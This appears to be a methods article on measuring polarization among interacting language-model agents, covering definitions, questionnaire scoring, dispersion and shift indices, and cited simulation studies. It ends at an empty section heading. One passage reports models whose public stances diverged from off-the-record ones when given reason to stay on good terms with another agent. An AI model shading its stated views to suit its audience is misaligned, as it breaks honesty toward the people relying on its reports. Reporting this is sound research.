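# Measuring Polarization in Populations of Interacting Language-Model Agents

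## What polarization means for a group of language-model agents

A language-model agent is one running copy of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, together with its own instructions and memory. Several agents that can influence one another, usually by reading each other's messages, form a population. Social scientists use such populations as stand-ins for people, to simulate a debate or a social network without recruiting anyone. Engineers let agents discuss a question, hoping the group will answer it better than a single agent would. Opinions in the group can change as the agents exchange messages. The agents may come to agree, divide into camps, move together toward an extreme, or end up mainly in contact with agents that already agree with them. Researchers have called all of these outcomes "polarization", including agreement.

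Much of the vocabulary comes from opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how views spread through a group. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) describes the field's usual set-up as a population of agents who interact in a network and whose opinions are real numbers. Language-model agents produce text, so researchers need a further step to get numbers from them.

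### A typical study

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) uses a design similar to many others. Each run simulated one population of ten agents, all copies of the same model, over 20 rounds. The researchers gave every agent a persona consisting of a one-sentence description and an opening stance on government subsidies for electric vehicles, from −1 (subsidies are wasteful) to +1 (aggressive subsidy is justified and urgent). In each round, every agent wrote a statement in light of the previous round's statements, then filled in a fixed six-item questionnaire, from which the researchers calculated its current opinion. They repeated the run five times for each of six models.

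Disagreement shrank in all six cases. The standard deviation of opinions began at 0.47 and fell to 0.08 among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to 0.36 among copies of Claude Sonnet 5. As a control, the team also ran populations that answered the questionnaire each round without writing or receiving any statements. Claude Opus 5 agents converged about as much in the control (0.14) as they did with discussion (0.16), so that model's convergence is not evidence that its agents persuaded one another.

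Other designs change how the agents interact. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) simulated a social network, in most runs with 100 agents and 30 rounds. Each agent had a 40% chance of being active in any round. An active agent received up to ten posts chosen by a recommendation formula and took one action, such as posting, replying, or following another agent. Every five rounds, Bin Tareaf asked each agent for its opinion in private, so that the measurement would not depend on how willing the agent was to post. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) used a much simpler exchange, in which each agent sat on a square grid, saw only the "yes" or "no" of its four neighbours, and replied with the state it would like to have.

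### Why copies of one model can disagree

The agents in a population usually share one set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, so they often give identical answers.

One source of variation is random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. Two copies with exactly the same input can therefore write different things, though they may not express different opinions. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, told four models the rule for scoring a choice between two states, and each model picked the state held by most of its neighbours in 256 of 256 queries. Raising the temperature changed the wording of replies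 but not how often a model chose a worse-scoring option. The models differed when several moves were about equally good. In a traffic task, when a blocked agent met the same situation again, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer about half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra about one time in twenty. Bin Tareaf, by contrast, had to discard a quiz question on the population of Kenya because every agent gave the same figure.

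Instructions are a much stronger source of difference. An agent with a persona that opposes subsidies starts from different text than one with a persona that favours them, so the model continues each differently. Much of the disagreement in published simulations comes from such instructions. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that populations with a neutral start divided only when agents were given committed personas or group labels. As they acknowledge, their results are therefore about whether discussion preserves or widens a division that they introduced themselves.

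The remaining source is message history. Each agent's input grows with the messages it receives and with its own earlier answers, so two agents with the same instructions end up with different inputs. Sampling also affects the history, which in turn affects later samples. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) describes how one agent's arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the next agent, which can lead a whole population to agree on a label that none of them favoured at first.

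### The meanings of polarization

*Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses of "polarization" in research on human opinion and offers them only as a starter set. For any two of these senses, polarization can rise in one while it stays the same or falls in the other. For studies of language-model agents, a coarser division into dispersion, split, group polarization and segregation is mostly enough.

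Dispersion is how far apart opinions are across the whole population. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, put it first among their dimensions of polarization, reasoning that a centrist consensus is harder to maintain when opinion is more dispersed. Bramson and colleagues distinguish dispersion, which depends on every member's opinion, from what they call spread, which is the distance between the two most extreme members and can therefore be determined by a single outlier.

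A split is a division into separate camps. For DiMaggio and colleagues, who call this bimodality, the mark of it is a sparsely occupied middle, and it matters because people in the middle can often broker between the extremes. They insist that a split is a different thing from distance. Opinion can fall into two clear camps within a narrow range, or lie evenly across a very wide one. "The agents split" is still a loose claim, since five of the nine senses in Bramson and colleagues concern groups: how many there are, how cleanly they separate, how far apart their averages lie, how closely each group agrees internally, and how equal they are in size. (The two senses not yet mentioned concern how much of the opinion scale stands empty, and in how many separate stretches.)

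Group polarization, a term from social psychology, confuses newcomers because it doesn't require a group to divide. As Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) define it in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, it occurs when all members start on the same side of an issue's neutral point and the group's average is further from that point after discussion than before. In *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment*, Gabbay (2019) contrasts this with the conventional picture of people diverging toward opposite poles, and describes an experiment in which some groups polarized in the first sense but not the second. Groups of three people who had picked the same team in an American football game discussed how much to bet on it. Of 198 groups, 169 settled on a single wager. Among these, the groups that had picked the favourite ended with higher wagers, on average, than they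 had started with, so they polarized even though their internal disagreement vanished. Groups that had picked the underdog showed no systematic shift of this kind.

Work on language models also uses this sense of polarization, which goes back to the psychologists Moscovici and Zavalloni. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tests for it by having agents discuss one question until they agree. Dispersion at the end of a successful discussion would therefore be uninformative, and the only result is the movement of the average.

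Segregation, commonly called an echo chamber, means that agents are connected to, or receive messages from, mainly those who agree with them. Bramson and colleagues do not count it as a sense of opinion polarization because it is a feature of the network and may either produce divided opinions or result from them. Bin Tareaf varied how much the agents' assigned personalities differed and found that varied societies held more dispersed opinions but were less segregated. Uniform societies were "consensual echo chambers", with little disagreement and little contact between the agents who did disagree. The lack of contact is partly arithmetic, because once nearly everyone is on one side, nearly every connection joins two agents who agree, whatever the agents do. Bin Tareaf therefore always interprets the echo-chamber measure alongside the variance of opinion.

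Under any of these meanings, polarization can be a state (the population is divided now) or a process (it is becoming more divided), and a population can be polarizing while it is still close to agreement. Researchers who study several topics also have to check whether the same agents oppose each other on all of them. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a world in which everyone takes an extreme position on every question but picks each side by flipping a coin. Opinion on each question would be as divided as possible, but there would be no lasting camps, and they expect such a world to produce gridlock rather than civil strife.

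### The opposite usage in physics

Papers that borrow from physics often use "polarization" to mean alignment, which is nearly the opposite of division. In research on flocks, polarization measures how closely the headings of moving particles agree. *Active Neural Matter* (2026) uses the term this way, and a flock that turns together keeps a polarization near 1. Tanaka likewise uses the term for language-model agents, applying it to the concentration U, which reaches its maximum of 1 at consensus. In that paper, "drift-induced polarization" means agreement that arose by chance, whereas a reader who took the phrase in its political sense would expect division.

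The habit is not universal. De Nobili uses the same physical analogies but calls alignment "magnetization", and *Physics of Agents* (2026) uses a quantity designed to distinguish polarization from consensus. The safest check is whether the measure reaches its maximum when all agents agree. If it does, the paper is about alignment.

### Five example populations

Five small populations make the differences concrete. Each has ten agents with opinions on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 is neutral.

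| Population | Opinions | Dispersed? | Split into camps? | Aligned, as in physics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN SPREAD | two each at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 | yes | no | no |
| EQUAL CAMPS | five at −1, five at +1 | as far as the scale allows | yes | no |
| LONE DISSENTER | nine at +1, one at −1 | somewhat | only if one agent makes a camp | mostly |
| SMALL GAP | five at 0.49, five at 0.51 | hardly | in shape only | almost completely |
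| EXTREME AGREEMENT | all ten at +0.9 | no | no | completely |

EQUAL CAMPS is what most people mean by polarization, and dispersion and split both identify it. In EVEN SPREAD, the most extreme agents are just as far apart, but the rest are spread evenly between them.

LONE DISSENTER is harder to classify. Its two positions are as far apart as those in EQUAL CAMPS, with nobody between them, but the groups are unequal in size. Bramson and colleagues regard a population with one dominant group and a few outliers as less polarized than one with evenly matched groups. Modellers have not always followed that intuition. In a well-known simulation by Deffuant and co-workers, more than 98% of the initially moderate agents end up near one extreme. Other researchers cite this result as polarization even though dispersion falls, but Bramson and colleagues doubt that the word fits.

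SMALL GAP has two clusters with an empty space between them, so a measure based only on shape will score it much like EQUAL CAMPS, even though its ten agents agree in substance. The gap of 0.02 is also smaller than the smallest change in a single agent's score that the questionnaire in a study like that of Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues could record. With six equally weighted items on a seven-point scale, moving one answer by one point shifts the score by about 0.06.

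Counting extreme answers would make EXTREME AGREEMENT look highly polarized. DiMaggio and colleagues warn against this measure because it cannot distinguish a population split between two poles from one gathered at a single pole. Whether EXTREME AGREEMENT shows group polarization depends on the agents' starting opinions, which are not in the table. If all ten agents began on the positive side, with an average of +0.4, then it does. If their average began at +0.95, they have moved back toward neutral. EVEN SPREAD and EQUAL CAMPS cannot result from group polarization, because it moves the average opinion away from zero and theirs is zero.

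None of the five shows whether the agents are segregated. The ten numbers in EQUAL CAMPS would be the same whether all the agents took part in one open discussion or each camp sat in its own closed room.

Each of the five populations can thus count as polarized in one sense but not in another, so researchers should begin by stating which kind of polarization they are claiming, on what question, and compared with what. They should then elicit an opinion from every agent, at the start as well as the end if the claim is about change. After that, they can compute indices that respond to the claimed outcome. The next step is to run controls, the most important of which has the same agents answer the same questions without messages from one another. Explaining the result comes last, because influence between agents, chance copying and the underlying model's own opinion can all leave a population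 in the same final state.

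## Getting a number for each agent's opinion

Researchers have to turn each agent's text into a number that an index can use. They decide whether to ask each agent privately or read its public statements, how many questions to ask and in what format, how often to ask, and how to process the answers. Any of these decisions can create agreement or disagreement that the discussion did not cause.

### Private answers and public statements

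Reading opinions from the discussion itself requires no extra calls to the model, but what an agent says in public can depend on its audience. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) showed this by having two copies of a model discuss a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript, in unequal professional roles. At every turn, the speaking agent gave a public statement and an off-the-record one that the other agent never saw. In the basic setting, the stances in the two statements differed about 3% of the time. When the prompt gave one agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other, that agent's stances differed roughly 40% of the time, with the ten models ranging from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

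A population can therefore look close to consensus in public while its private answers remain divided. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the private answer as the agent's real belief, because the same model produces both answers under different instructions. Researchers should use the public posts if they are studying what readers of a simulated platform would see, but ask the agents in private, as Bin Tareaf did, if they are studying whether discussion changed the agents' positions.

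### One rating or several

Asking a single question is quick, but the answer depends on its wording. Agents may show agreement bias, or acquiescence, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a tendency to endorse any statement regardless of content. The same paper advises against testing for this bias with questions that begin "don't you agree", since a "yes" to those is ambiguous. The usual protection against the bias is to ask several questions and word half of them so that agreeing expresses the opposite opinion.

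The questionnaire of Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues works this way. Agents grade six statements about electric-vehicle subsidies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three statements favour subsidies and three oppose them. The opinion score is

x = Σ wₖ sₖ (qₖ − (L+1)/2) ÷ [ (L−1)/2 × Σ wₖ ]

where qₖ is the grade for statement k, sₖ is +1 if the statement favours subsidies and −1 if it opposes them, wₖ is the statement's weight, and L is the number of points on the scale. The researchers also clip x to the range from −1 to +1, though valid grades can never take it outside. With seven points and equal weights, the calculation is short: subtract 4 from each grade, reverse the sign for opposing statements, add up the six results and divide by 18.

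The table scores an invented agent that moderately favours subsidies, alongside one that strongly agrees with everything.

| Statement, abridged | sₖ | Moderate supporter: grade | Contribution | Agrees with everything: grade | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies are the fastest realistic way to cut transport emissions | +1 | 6 | +2 | 7 | +3 |
| They mainly help richer people who would have bought anyway | −1 | 3 | +1 | 7 | −3 |
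| Chargers will come too slowly without public funding | +1 | 6 | +2 | 7 | +3 |
| The market should decide the pace | −1 | 2 | +2 | 7 | −3 |
| The benefits outweigh the cost to taxpayers | +1 | 6 | +2 | 7 | +3 |
| The money would do more good elsewhere | −1 | 4 | 0 | 7 | −3 |
| **Sum, and score x** | | | **9, x = 0.5** | | **0, x = 0** |

The second agent scores 0 because its agreement with the opposing statements cancels its agreement with the favourable ones. Milder agreement bias cancels too. If the moderate supporter raised every grade by one point, its score would still be 0.5, but on a questionnaire with only the three favourable statements, its score would rise from 0.67 to 1. The cancellation works as long as the favourable and opposing statements carry equal total weight.

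A score of 0 is ambiguous. An agent that answers 4 every time scores 0, and so does an agent that agrees with everything. Only the raw grades distinguish them, averaging 4 for the first agent and 7 for the second, so researchers should keep the individual grades.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report that agents gave all six statements the same grade in only 1–1.5% of surveys. Grades on the favourable and opposing halves correlated at −0.83 to −0.95, so agents that endorsed one half tended to reject the other. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a questionnaire's items rise and fall together across respondents, ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, where the maximum is 1.

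The alpha values are weaker evidence than they seem. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) found an average alpha of 0.87 for model-generated answers and 0.75 for human ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models on workplace questionnaires and warns that overly coherent answers make such statistics look better than human data would justify. A high alpha also doesn't show that an agent would give the same answers if asked again. The negative correlation between the halves is more useful, because agreement bias would make it more positive.

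### Rating scales, forced choices and embeddings

A forced choice, such as the "yes" or "no" in De Nobili's grid, is easy to record but discards how strongly an agent leans. Suppose ten agents hold mild opinions spaced evenly from −0.45 to +0.45. If they must answer yes or no, five end up on each side, and the data are identical to EQUAL CAMPS.

Rating scales have the same problem at the boundary between any two answer options. On a five-point scale with options at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, five agents at 0.24 choose 0 and five agents at 0.26 choose 0.5. The scale turns a difference of 0.02 into two false clusters 0.5 apart. The same scale would hide the gap in SMALL GAP, since all ten of its agents would choose 0.5. With equal weights, the six-item score can take 37 values, which makes false clusters less likely, but agents may not use all the answer options. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found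 that the grades within one completed questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79 points for models and 1.19 for people. A simple test is to repeat the measurement with a different number of answer options, since clusters that move with the options come from the scale.

Some answers need to be recorded as angles. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) asked 50 agents to estimate a time of day. An ordinary variance would treat 23:59 and 00:00 as almost a day apart, so they converted each time to an angle on a clock face.

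Researchers can also measure opinion from the text agents write, without asking them questions. An embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Embeddings can capture changes in how agents argue that a rating would not show. But they have no built-in direction for "in favour" and "against", and two texts on the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they take opposite sides.

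A second model can rate an agent's text to get the direction of its opinion, but the conversion biases the result. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model, then used one model to turn the number into speech and another to turn the speech back into a number. In every model tested, the number that reached listeners differed systematically from the speaker's stored belief.

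### Frequency, memory and temperature

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues asked agents for their opinions every round, which shows the path of each opinion. Asking only at the start and end takes fewer queries but shows only the net change. Frequent questions distort the results more if agents see their earlier answers. Agents in that study saw their own recent opinions, so an agent could become more consistent simply by reading them.

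In *Calibrating the Instrument* (Degli Esposti, 2026), 120 simulated residents of a fictional Italian town rated their trust in the municipality before and after reading an announcement. The software recorded each rating but never added it to the text that the agent saw later. The study also compared the first ratings with hidden trust levels, which were reflected in the residents' background stories but which the model was never given as numbers. The correlation was about 0.9. Other studies could copy this check.

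The question itself can also influence an agent. Bin Tareaf's private question originally included reminders of the agent's previous answer and of the average opinion in the posts it had seen. Rerunning ten conditions without the reminders produced more extreme opinions and reversed the sign of 7 of 36 effects, though the main findings still held.

Bin Tareaf lowered the temperature from 0.7 for the agents' actions to 0.3 for the opinion questions, to make the answers more repeatable. How much this helps depends on the model. Degli Esposti repeated one announcement 20 times for each of three residents, using a DeepSeek model, and found about the same noise at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had models answer a survey in the role of real American respondents. At a higher temperature,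 the repeatability of Qwen3.8-27B's answers fell from 52% to 34% of the human level, while Gemma 4's fell only from 98% to 90%. Raising the temperature to make a population more diverse is therefore risky, because some of the added variety may be noise. With open models, researchers can avoid sampling altogether. Bang and colleagues read the probability of each possible answer directly, which gives an agent's average answer and its noise from one query.

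### Errors that resemble opinions

**Noise.** The variance of recorded opinions has two parts: the variance between the agents' typical answers, and noise, which is the variance of each agent's answers around its own typical answer. Bang and colleagues define reliability as the share of the total variance that lies between agents. Degli Esposti's repeated trials put the noise in a before-and-after change at about 0.77 points on a ten-point scale. If both ratings contribute equally and independently, the noise in one rating is about 0.54 points, or 0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1. Ten agents with the same typical answer would then show a standard deviation of about 0.12, six times the gap in SMALL GAP.

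Random variation in an agent's answers can also look like persuasion. Bang and colleagues drew two independent answers from the same Qwen persona and counted how often they fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. This happened in 14.9–18.1% of cases with existing methods of building personas, and in 7.4% with a method they designed to make answers more consistent. Among people asked twice, ten days apart, the figure was 8.1%, which includes genuine changes of mind. Asking agents twice with no discussion in between shows how much their answers vary without persuasion. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) reports that 30 agents gave largely consistent answers when asked the same question 15 times. Such a test should include reworded questions, because Bang and colleagues found that rewording reduced reliability for every type of persona.

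In the worst case, agents' answers are no better than random. If agents chose each of the six grades at random, scores on the Djurdjevac Conrad questionnaire would have a standard deviation of about 0.27. The study reports values from 0.08 to 0.36 after discussion, so the dispersion alone could not rule out random answering. The strong negative correlation between the two halves does rule it out, because random grades would give a correlation near zero. As a more general precaution, Hirota and colleagues ran the same experiment with agents that answered at random, to see what values their measures would give without a language model.

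**Response style.** A persona written in strong language may lead an agent to choose strong answers on every subject. Adding a neutral filler topic tests for this. If the populations with extreme opinions on the contested topic also give unusual answers on the filler, the scale is at least partly measuring response style. In Bin Tareaf's personality study, extreme opinions and unusual filler answers were unrelated in the main model but strongly associated in another.

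An agent that has already given the highest answer on the scale cannot record a more extreme opinion. As other agents move toward that answer, dispersion falls even if the agents' arguments keep becoming more extreme. A large share of agents at exactly the maximum or minimum value is a sign of this problem. The six-item score is less prone to it than a single rating, because an agent reaches +1 only by giving the most extreme grade to all six statements.

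**Failed calls.** Sometimes the model's server returns an error, or the answer is unreadable. Hirota and colleagues retried such calls and, if that failed, reused the agent's previous estimate. This makes the agent look stubborn, so they flagged every reused value and excluded it when averaging that agent's results. The software in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) instead records the choice "GREEN" after ten failed attempts. Enough of these failures would look like convergence on green. Bin Tareaf's software stops a run when too many calls fail. Any study should report how many of its recorded opinions are substitutes for failed calls.

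### When wording and ratings disagree

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, measured each agent's opinion both by rating and by text. Each population had 50 Llama 3.2 agents, which could read one another's opinions and reasons over ten rounds. Between zero and ten "biased" agents held a fixed rating of +2 (strongly agree) but wrote new reasons each round. The others, called neutral, started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move one step per round. The researchers ran each set-up 15 times.

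| Topic | Mean shift of neutral agents, no biased agents | With 4 biased agents | With 10 biased agents | Final distance from +2, with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.68 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.55 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.51 | 1.91 | 0.14 |
| Climate action | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

For the text measure, Berjawi and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each neutral agent's final reasons and those of every biased agent, and averaged the results. Similarity rose with the number of biased agents on all four topics. The researchers conclude that wording converged faster and more completely than ratings, so anyone monitoring only the text would overestimate how much the agents agreed. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) also reports that agents' wording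 converges when they read a shared feed.

The two measures rank the topics differently. With many biased agents, AI safety had the most similar wording but the smallest shift in ratings, while climate had the least similar wording and the largest shift. Much of this difference comes from the ratings. On three topics, neutral agents moved well toward agreement even with no biased agents present, and with ten biased agents, their ratings reached the end of the scale. Subtracting the shift that occurred without biased agents leaves a shift of 1.47 for AI safety and between 1.13 and 1.23 for the other topics, which puts AI safety first on both measures.

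The claim that wording converged "more" is also hard to test, because a cosine similarity and a step on a rating scale have no common unit. Biased agents rewrote their reasons every round, so some of the similarity may come from adopting the neutral agents' vocabulary. The formula is also undefined when there are no biased agents, although the published heatmap includes that case. A better baseline would be the similarity between agents who discuss the same topic but give opposite ratings. If their texts are nearly as similar as those of agents who agree, the embedding mostly reflects the topic.

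## Measuring spread, extremity and movement of the group

Once each agent has a number, or two if the researchers asked before and after the discussion, a few formulas summarise the population. In these, xᵢ is the opinion of agent i on the scale from −1 to +1, N is the number of agents, and m is their mean opinion.

### How far apart the agents are

The variance, V, is the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation, s, is its square root and has the same units as the opinions themselves:

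V = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − m)² and s = √V

The mean pairwise distance, P, is the average gap between two different agents. The sum runs over every pair once:

P = 2 ÷ [N(N − 1)] × Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The table applies these formulas to the five example populations. Its last two columns show extremity and entropy, which the section covers later.

| Population | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Mean pairwise distance | Extremity | Entropy (bits) |
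|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN SPREAD | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.6 | 2.32 |
| EQUAL CAMPS | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 | 1 | 1 |
| LONE DISSENTER | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.47 |
| SMALL GAP | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| EXTREME AGREEMENT | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Variance correctly separates EQUAL CAMPS, which has the largest variance possible on this scale, from SMALL GAP, which has almost none. But distributions with different shapes can have the same variance. Five agents at −0.71 and five at +0.71 have the same variance as EVEN SPREAD, so a claim about camps needs a separate test of bimodality. Variance can also depend heavily on one agent. In LONE DISSENTER, nine agents are 0.2 from the mean and one is 1.8 away, so the dissenter accounts for 3.24 of the 3.6 total squared distance.

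Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2016), in *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures*, use another measure of dispersion, the average absolute distance from the mean, because researchers can calculate it from published survey totals. They also find mean pairwise distance useful in their own simulations. With any measure, a study should state the scale, because a standard deviation of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to +1 is about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some software computes variance by dividing by N − 1 instead of N, which would put EQUAL CAMPS at 1.11.

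A more basic objection is that the spacing of an opinion scale is arbitrary. According to *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models* (2020), if x is a valid scale for opinions about vaccination, then so is x², since it keeps people in the same order. Changing the scale this way can reverse a comparison of spread between two populations. Suppose half of one population is at 0 and half at 0.6, while half of another is at 0.5 and half at 1. The first has the larger standard deviation, 0.3 against 0.25. After squaring, the second does, 0.375 against 0.18. Any such change of scale preserves complete agreement, but it may not preserve small differences in variance between populations in different parts of the scale.

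*How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) criticises variance because its behaviour in simple models doesn't match the way polarization seems to develop in society, and favours group-based measures, such as how much people agree with those around them. This is a good argument against using variance to measure segregation, but variance still suits claims about how far apart opinions are.

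### How extreme the opinions are

Extremity, E, is the agents' average distance from the neutral point:

E = (1/N) × Σ |xᵢ|

EXTREME AGREEMENT has no variance but an extremity of 0.9. Like a count of extreme answers, extremity doesn't depend on which end of the scale an agent is at, so EQUAL CAMPS and LONE DISSENTER both score 1. Extremity is also nearly the same for SMALL GAP (0.5) and EVEN SPREAD (0.6), although only one of the two populations agrees. Reporting variance and extremity together avoids most of this confusion.

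The extremity of a group's members can differ from the extremity of their mean, |m|. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude (1973), in *Group-Induced Extremization*, illustrate this with four people who start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. After discussion, the last person moves to 0 and the others stay where they were. The group becomes more extreme, since its mean rises from 1.5 to 2, but its members are less extreme on average, since their mean distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2.

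Unlike variance, both versions depend on where neutral is. Gabbay and colleagues warn that even an obvious choice of neutral point, such as the middle of a questionnaire, can mislead. In their football experiment, the neutral bet was zero. The bet depended on the margin of victory, but they argue that the groups mainly discussed which team would win. Someone could bet on the underdog while still expecting the favourite to win, so the discussion and the bet had different neutral points. Gabbay and colleagues offer this as the reason only groups backing the favourite shifted.

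### Answers without an order

Variance is meaningless when the answers have no order, as when agents choose a name or a colour. Entropy, H, uses only the share pₖ of agents who give each answer k:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The entropy H is 0 when all agents give the same answer and rises as they spread over more answers. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of answers, which is 2 for EQUAL CAMPS and about 1.4 for LONE DISSENTER. The inverse of the concentration U, called the inverse Simpson index, is a related measure. The share of agents who give the most common answer is an even simpler measure. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) uses this share to measure consensus among agents whose beliefs are correct, incorrect or neither.

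Entropy is a poor index for opinions that have an order. If each position counts as a separate answer, EQUAL CAMPS and SMALL GAP both have an entropy of 1 bit, and EVEN SPREAD has more than either. High entropy means that opinion is fragmented, and researchers disagree on whether fragmentation is polarization. Bramson and colleagues have taken both sides on what they call coverage, the share of possible positions that at least one person holds. Their 2016 paper counts higher coverage as more polarization, while *Understanding Polarization* counts it as less. Researchers who use a diversity index therefore have to say whether a higher value means more polarization or less.

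### How far the agents move

The change in the group's mean from the first round to round T is the mean shift, m(T) − m(0). It is zero if agents move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also measure how far each agent travels. Their mean displacement, D, is

D = (1/N) × Σ |xᵢ(T) − xᵢ(0)|

Another measure is sign retention, S, the share of agents whose opinion has the same sign at the end as at the start. If the two camps in EQUAL CAMPS swapped sides, the mean, variance and extremity would not change, but D would be 2 and S would be 0.

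Sign retention (S) is a coarse measure because it misses movement within a side. In one experiment, the team gave ten agents firmly committed personas, five on each side of the subsidy question. Among copies of GPT-4.1, S was 1.00 even though the supporters' average rose from +0.67 to +0.91. *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026) addresses this problem by using two interview formats. Agents chose one of three stance groups, which records changes of side, and rated their stance from 1 to 7, which also records movement within a side.

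Agents that finish exactly at neutral can make S misleading. Claude Opus 5 had an S of 0.60 in the same experiment, although Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report that 20% of its agents crossed the midpoint. The likely reason is that another 20% ended at exactly 0, which is neither positive nor negative, so the formula counts them as having left their side. Researchers should report such agents separately.

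Mean displacement has the opposite weakness, because random variation in answers always adds to it. Degli Esposti's repeated trials showed noise of about 0.12 per rating, which would give a D of about 0.14 even if no agent changed its mind. In the experiment with committed personas, agents that never received a message had a D between 0.08 and 0.26, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5's D of 0.51 with discussion should therefore be compared with its D of 0.26 without discussion, not with zero.

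Researchers who ask for opinions every round can also check whether an agent moved steadily in one direction or back and forth. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* divides an agent's net displacement by its total movement and calls the result directedness. An agent that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and back to 0.3 has a net displacement of 0.1 and a total movement of 0.7, so its directedness is about 0.14. Low values suggest fluctuation more than persuasion.

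### Testing for group polarization

Moscovici and Zavalloni introduced the usual test for group polarization in 1969. As *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* describes it, participants rated their opinions individually, discussed them as a group until they agreed on a position, and then rated them individually again. About 140 male secondary-school students took part, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization*.

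Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, call any change in the group's mean a choice shift. To test for group polarization, researchers give the shift a sign according to the group's initial leaning:

G = sign of m(0) × [m(T) − m(0)]

A positive G means the group moved further in the direction it already favoured. For m(T), researchers can use either the agreed position or the mean of the later individual ratings. The individual ratings are better evidence of what members think, because the instruction to agree forces everyone into a single position. Lamm and colleagues report that, in the early experiments that collected both, the shift was still present in the individual ratings.

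Suppose ten agents start with two at each of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Their mean is +0.4 and their variance is 0.052. After discussion, all ten are at +0.9, as in EXTREME AGREEMENT. The variance has fallen to zero, so the group has reached consensus. G is +0.5, so group polarization has occurred as well. D is 0.5 and S is 1, because every agent moved outward on its own side.

Gabbay and colleagues' definition requires all members to start on the same side. The four-person example from Lamm and colleagues shows why, since G is +0.5 even though the only person who moved was a dissenter who gave up an opposing view. Lamm and colleagues thought such minority change accounted for much of the group polarization in the ten studies they reviewed, though one experiment by Myers and Bishop found that individual members also became more extreme. Researchers studying language-model agents can easily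 distinguish the two, because they have each agent's starting opinion and can calculate the change in E as well as G.

Signing each shift by the initial leaning matters most when researchers combine groups or topics. On Moscovici and Zavalloni's scale from −3 to +3, attitudes toward President de Gaulle became more favourable, going from 0.90 to 1.18, while attitudes toward Americans became more unfavourable, going from −0.61 to −1.09. The raw shifts of +0.28 and −0.48 average −0.10, which would suggest almost no effect. The signed shifts average +0.38.

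The same cancellation can occur inside a single population. Suppose all the agents in one discussion group move from +0.4 to +0.9, while all the agents in a separate group of equal size move from −0.4 to −0.9. The mean of the combined population stays at zero, but G is +0.5 in each group, and the overall variance rises from 0.16 to 0.81. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) models this kind of division, in which densely connected communities each become more extreme in their own direction. Researchers should therefore calculate G for each discussion group before averaging.

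The sign has to come from the group's own ratings before discussion. Lamm and colleagues point out that some studies use the leaning of the whole sample instead. In a sample that leans positive, a group that moves from −0.5 to −1 then counts as evidence against polarization, even though its discussion had the predicted effect. Ignoring the sign and averaging the sizes of the shifts is worse, because even random changes would produce a positive average.

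### Errors in before-and-after comparisons

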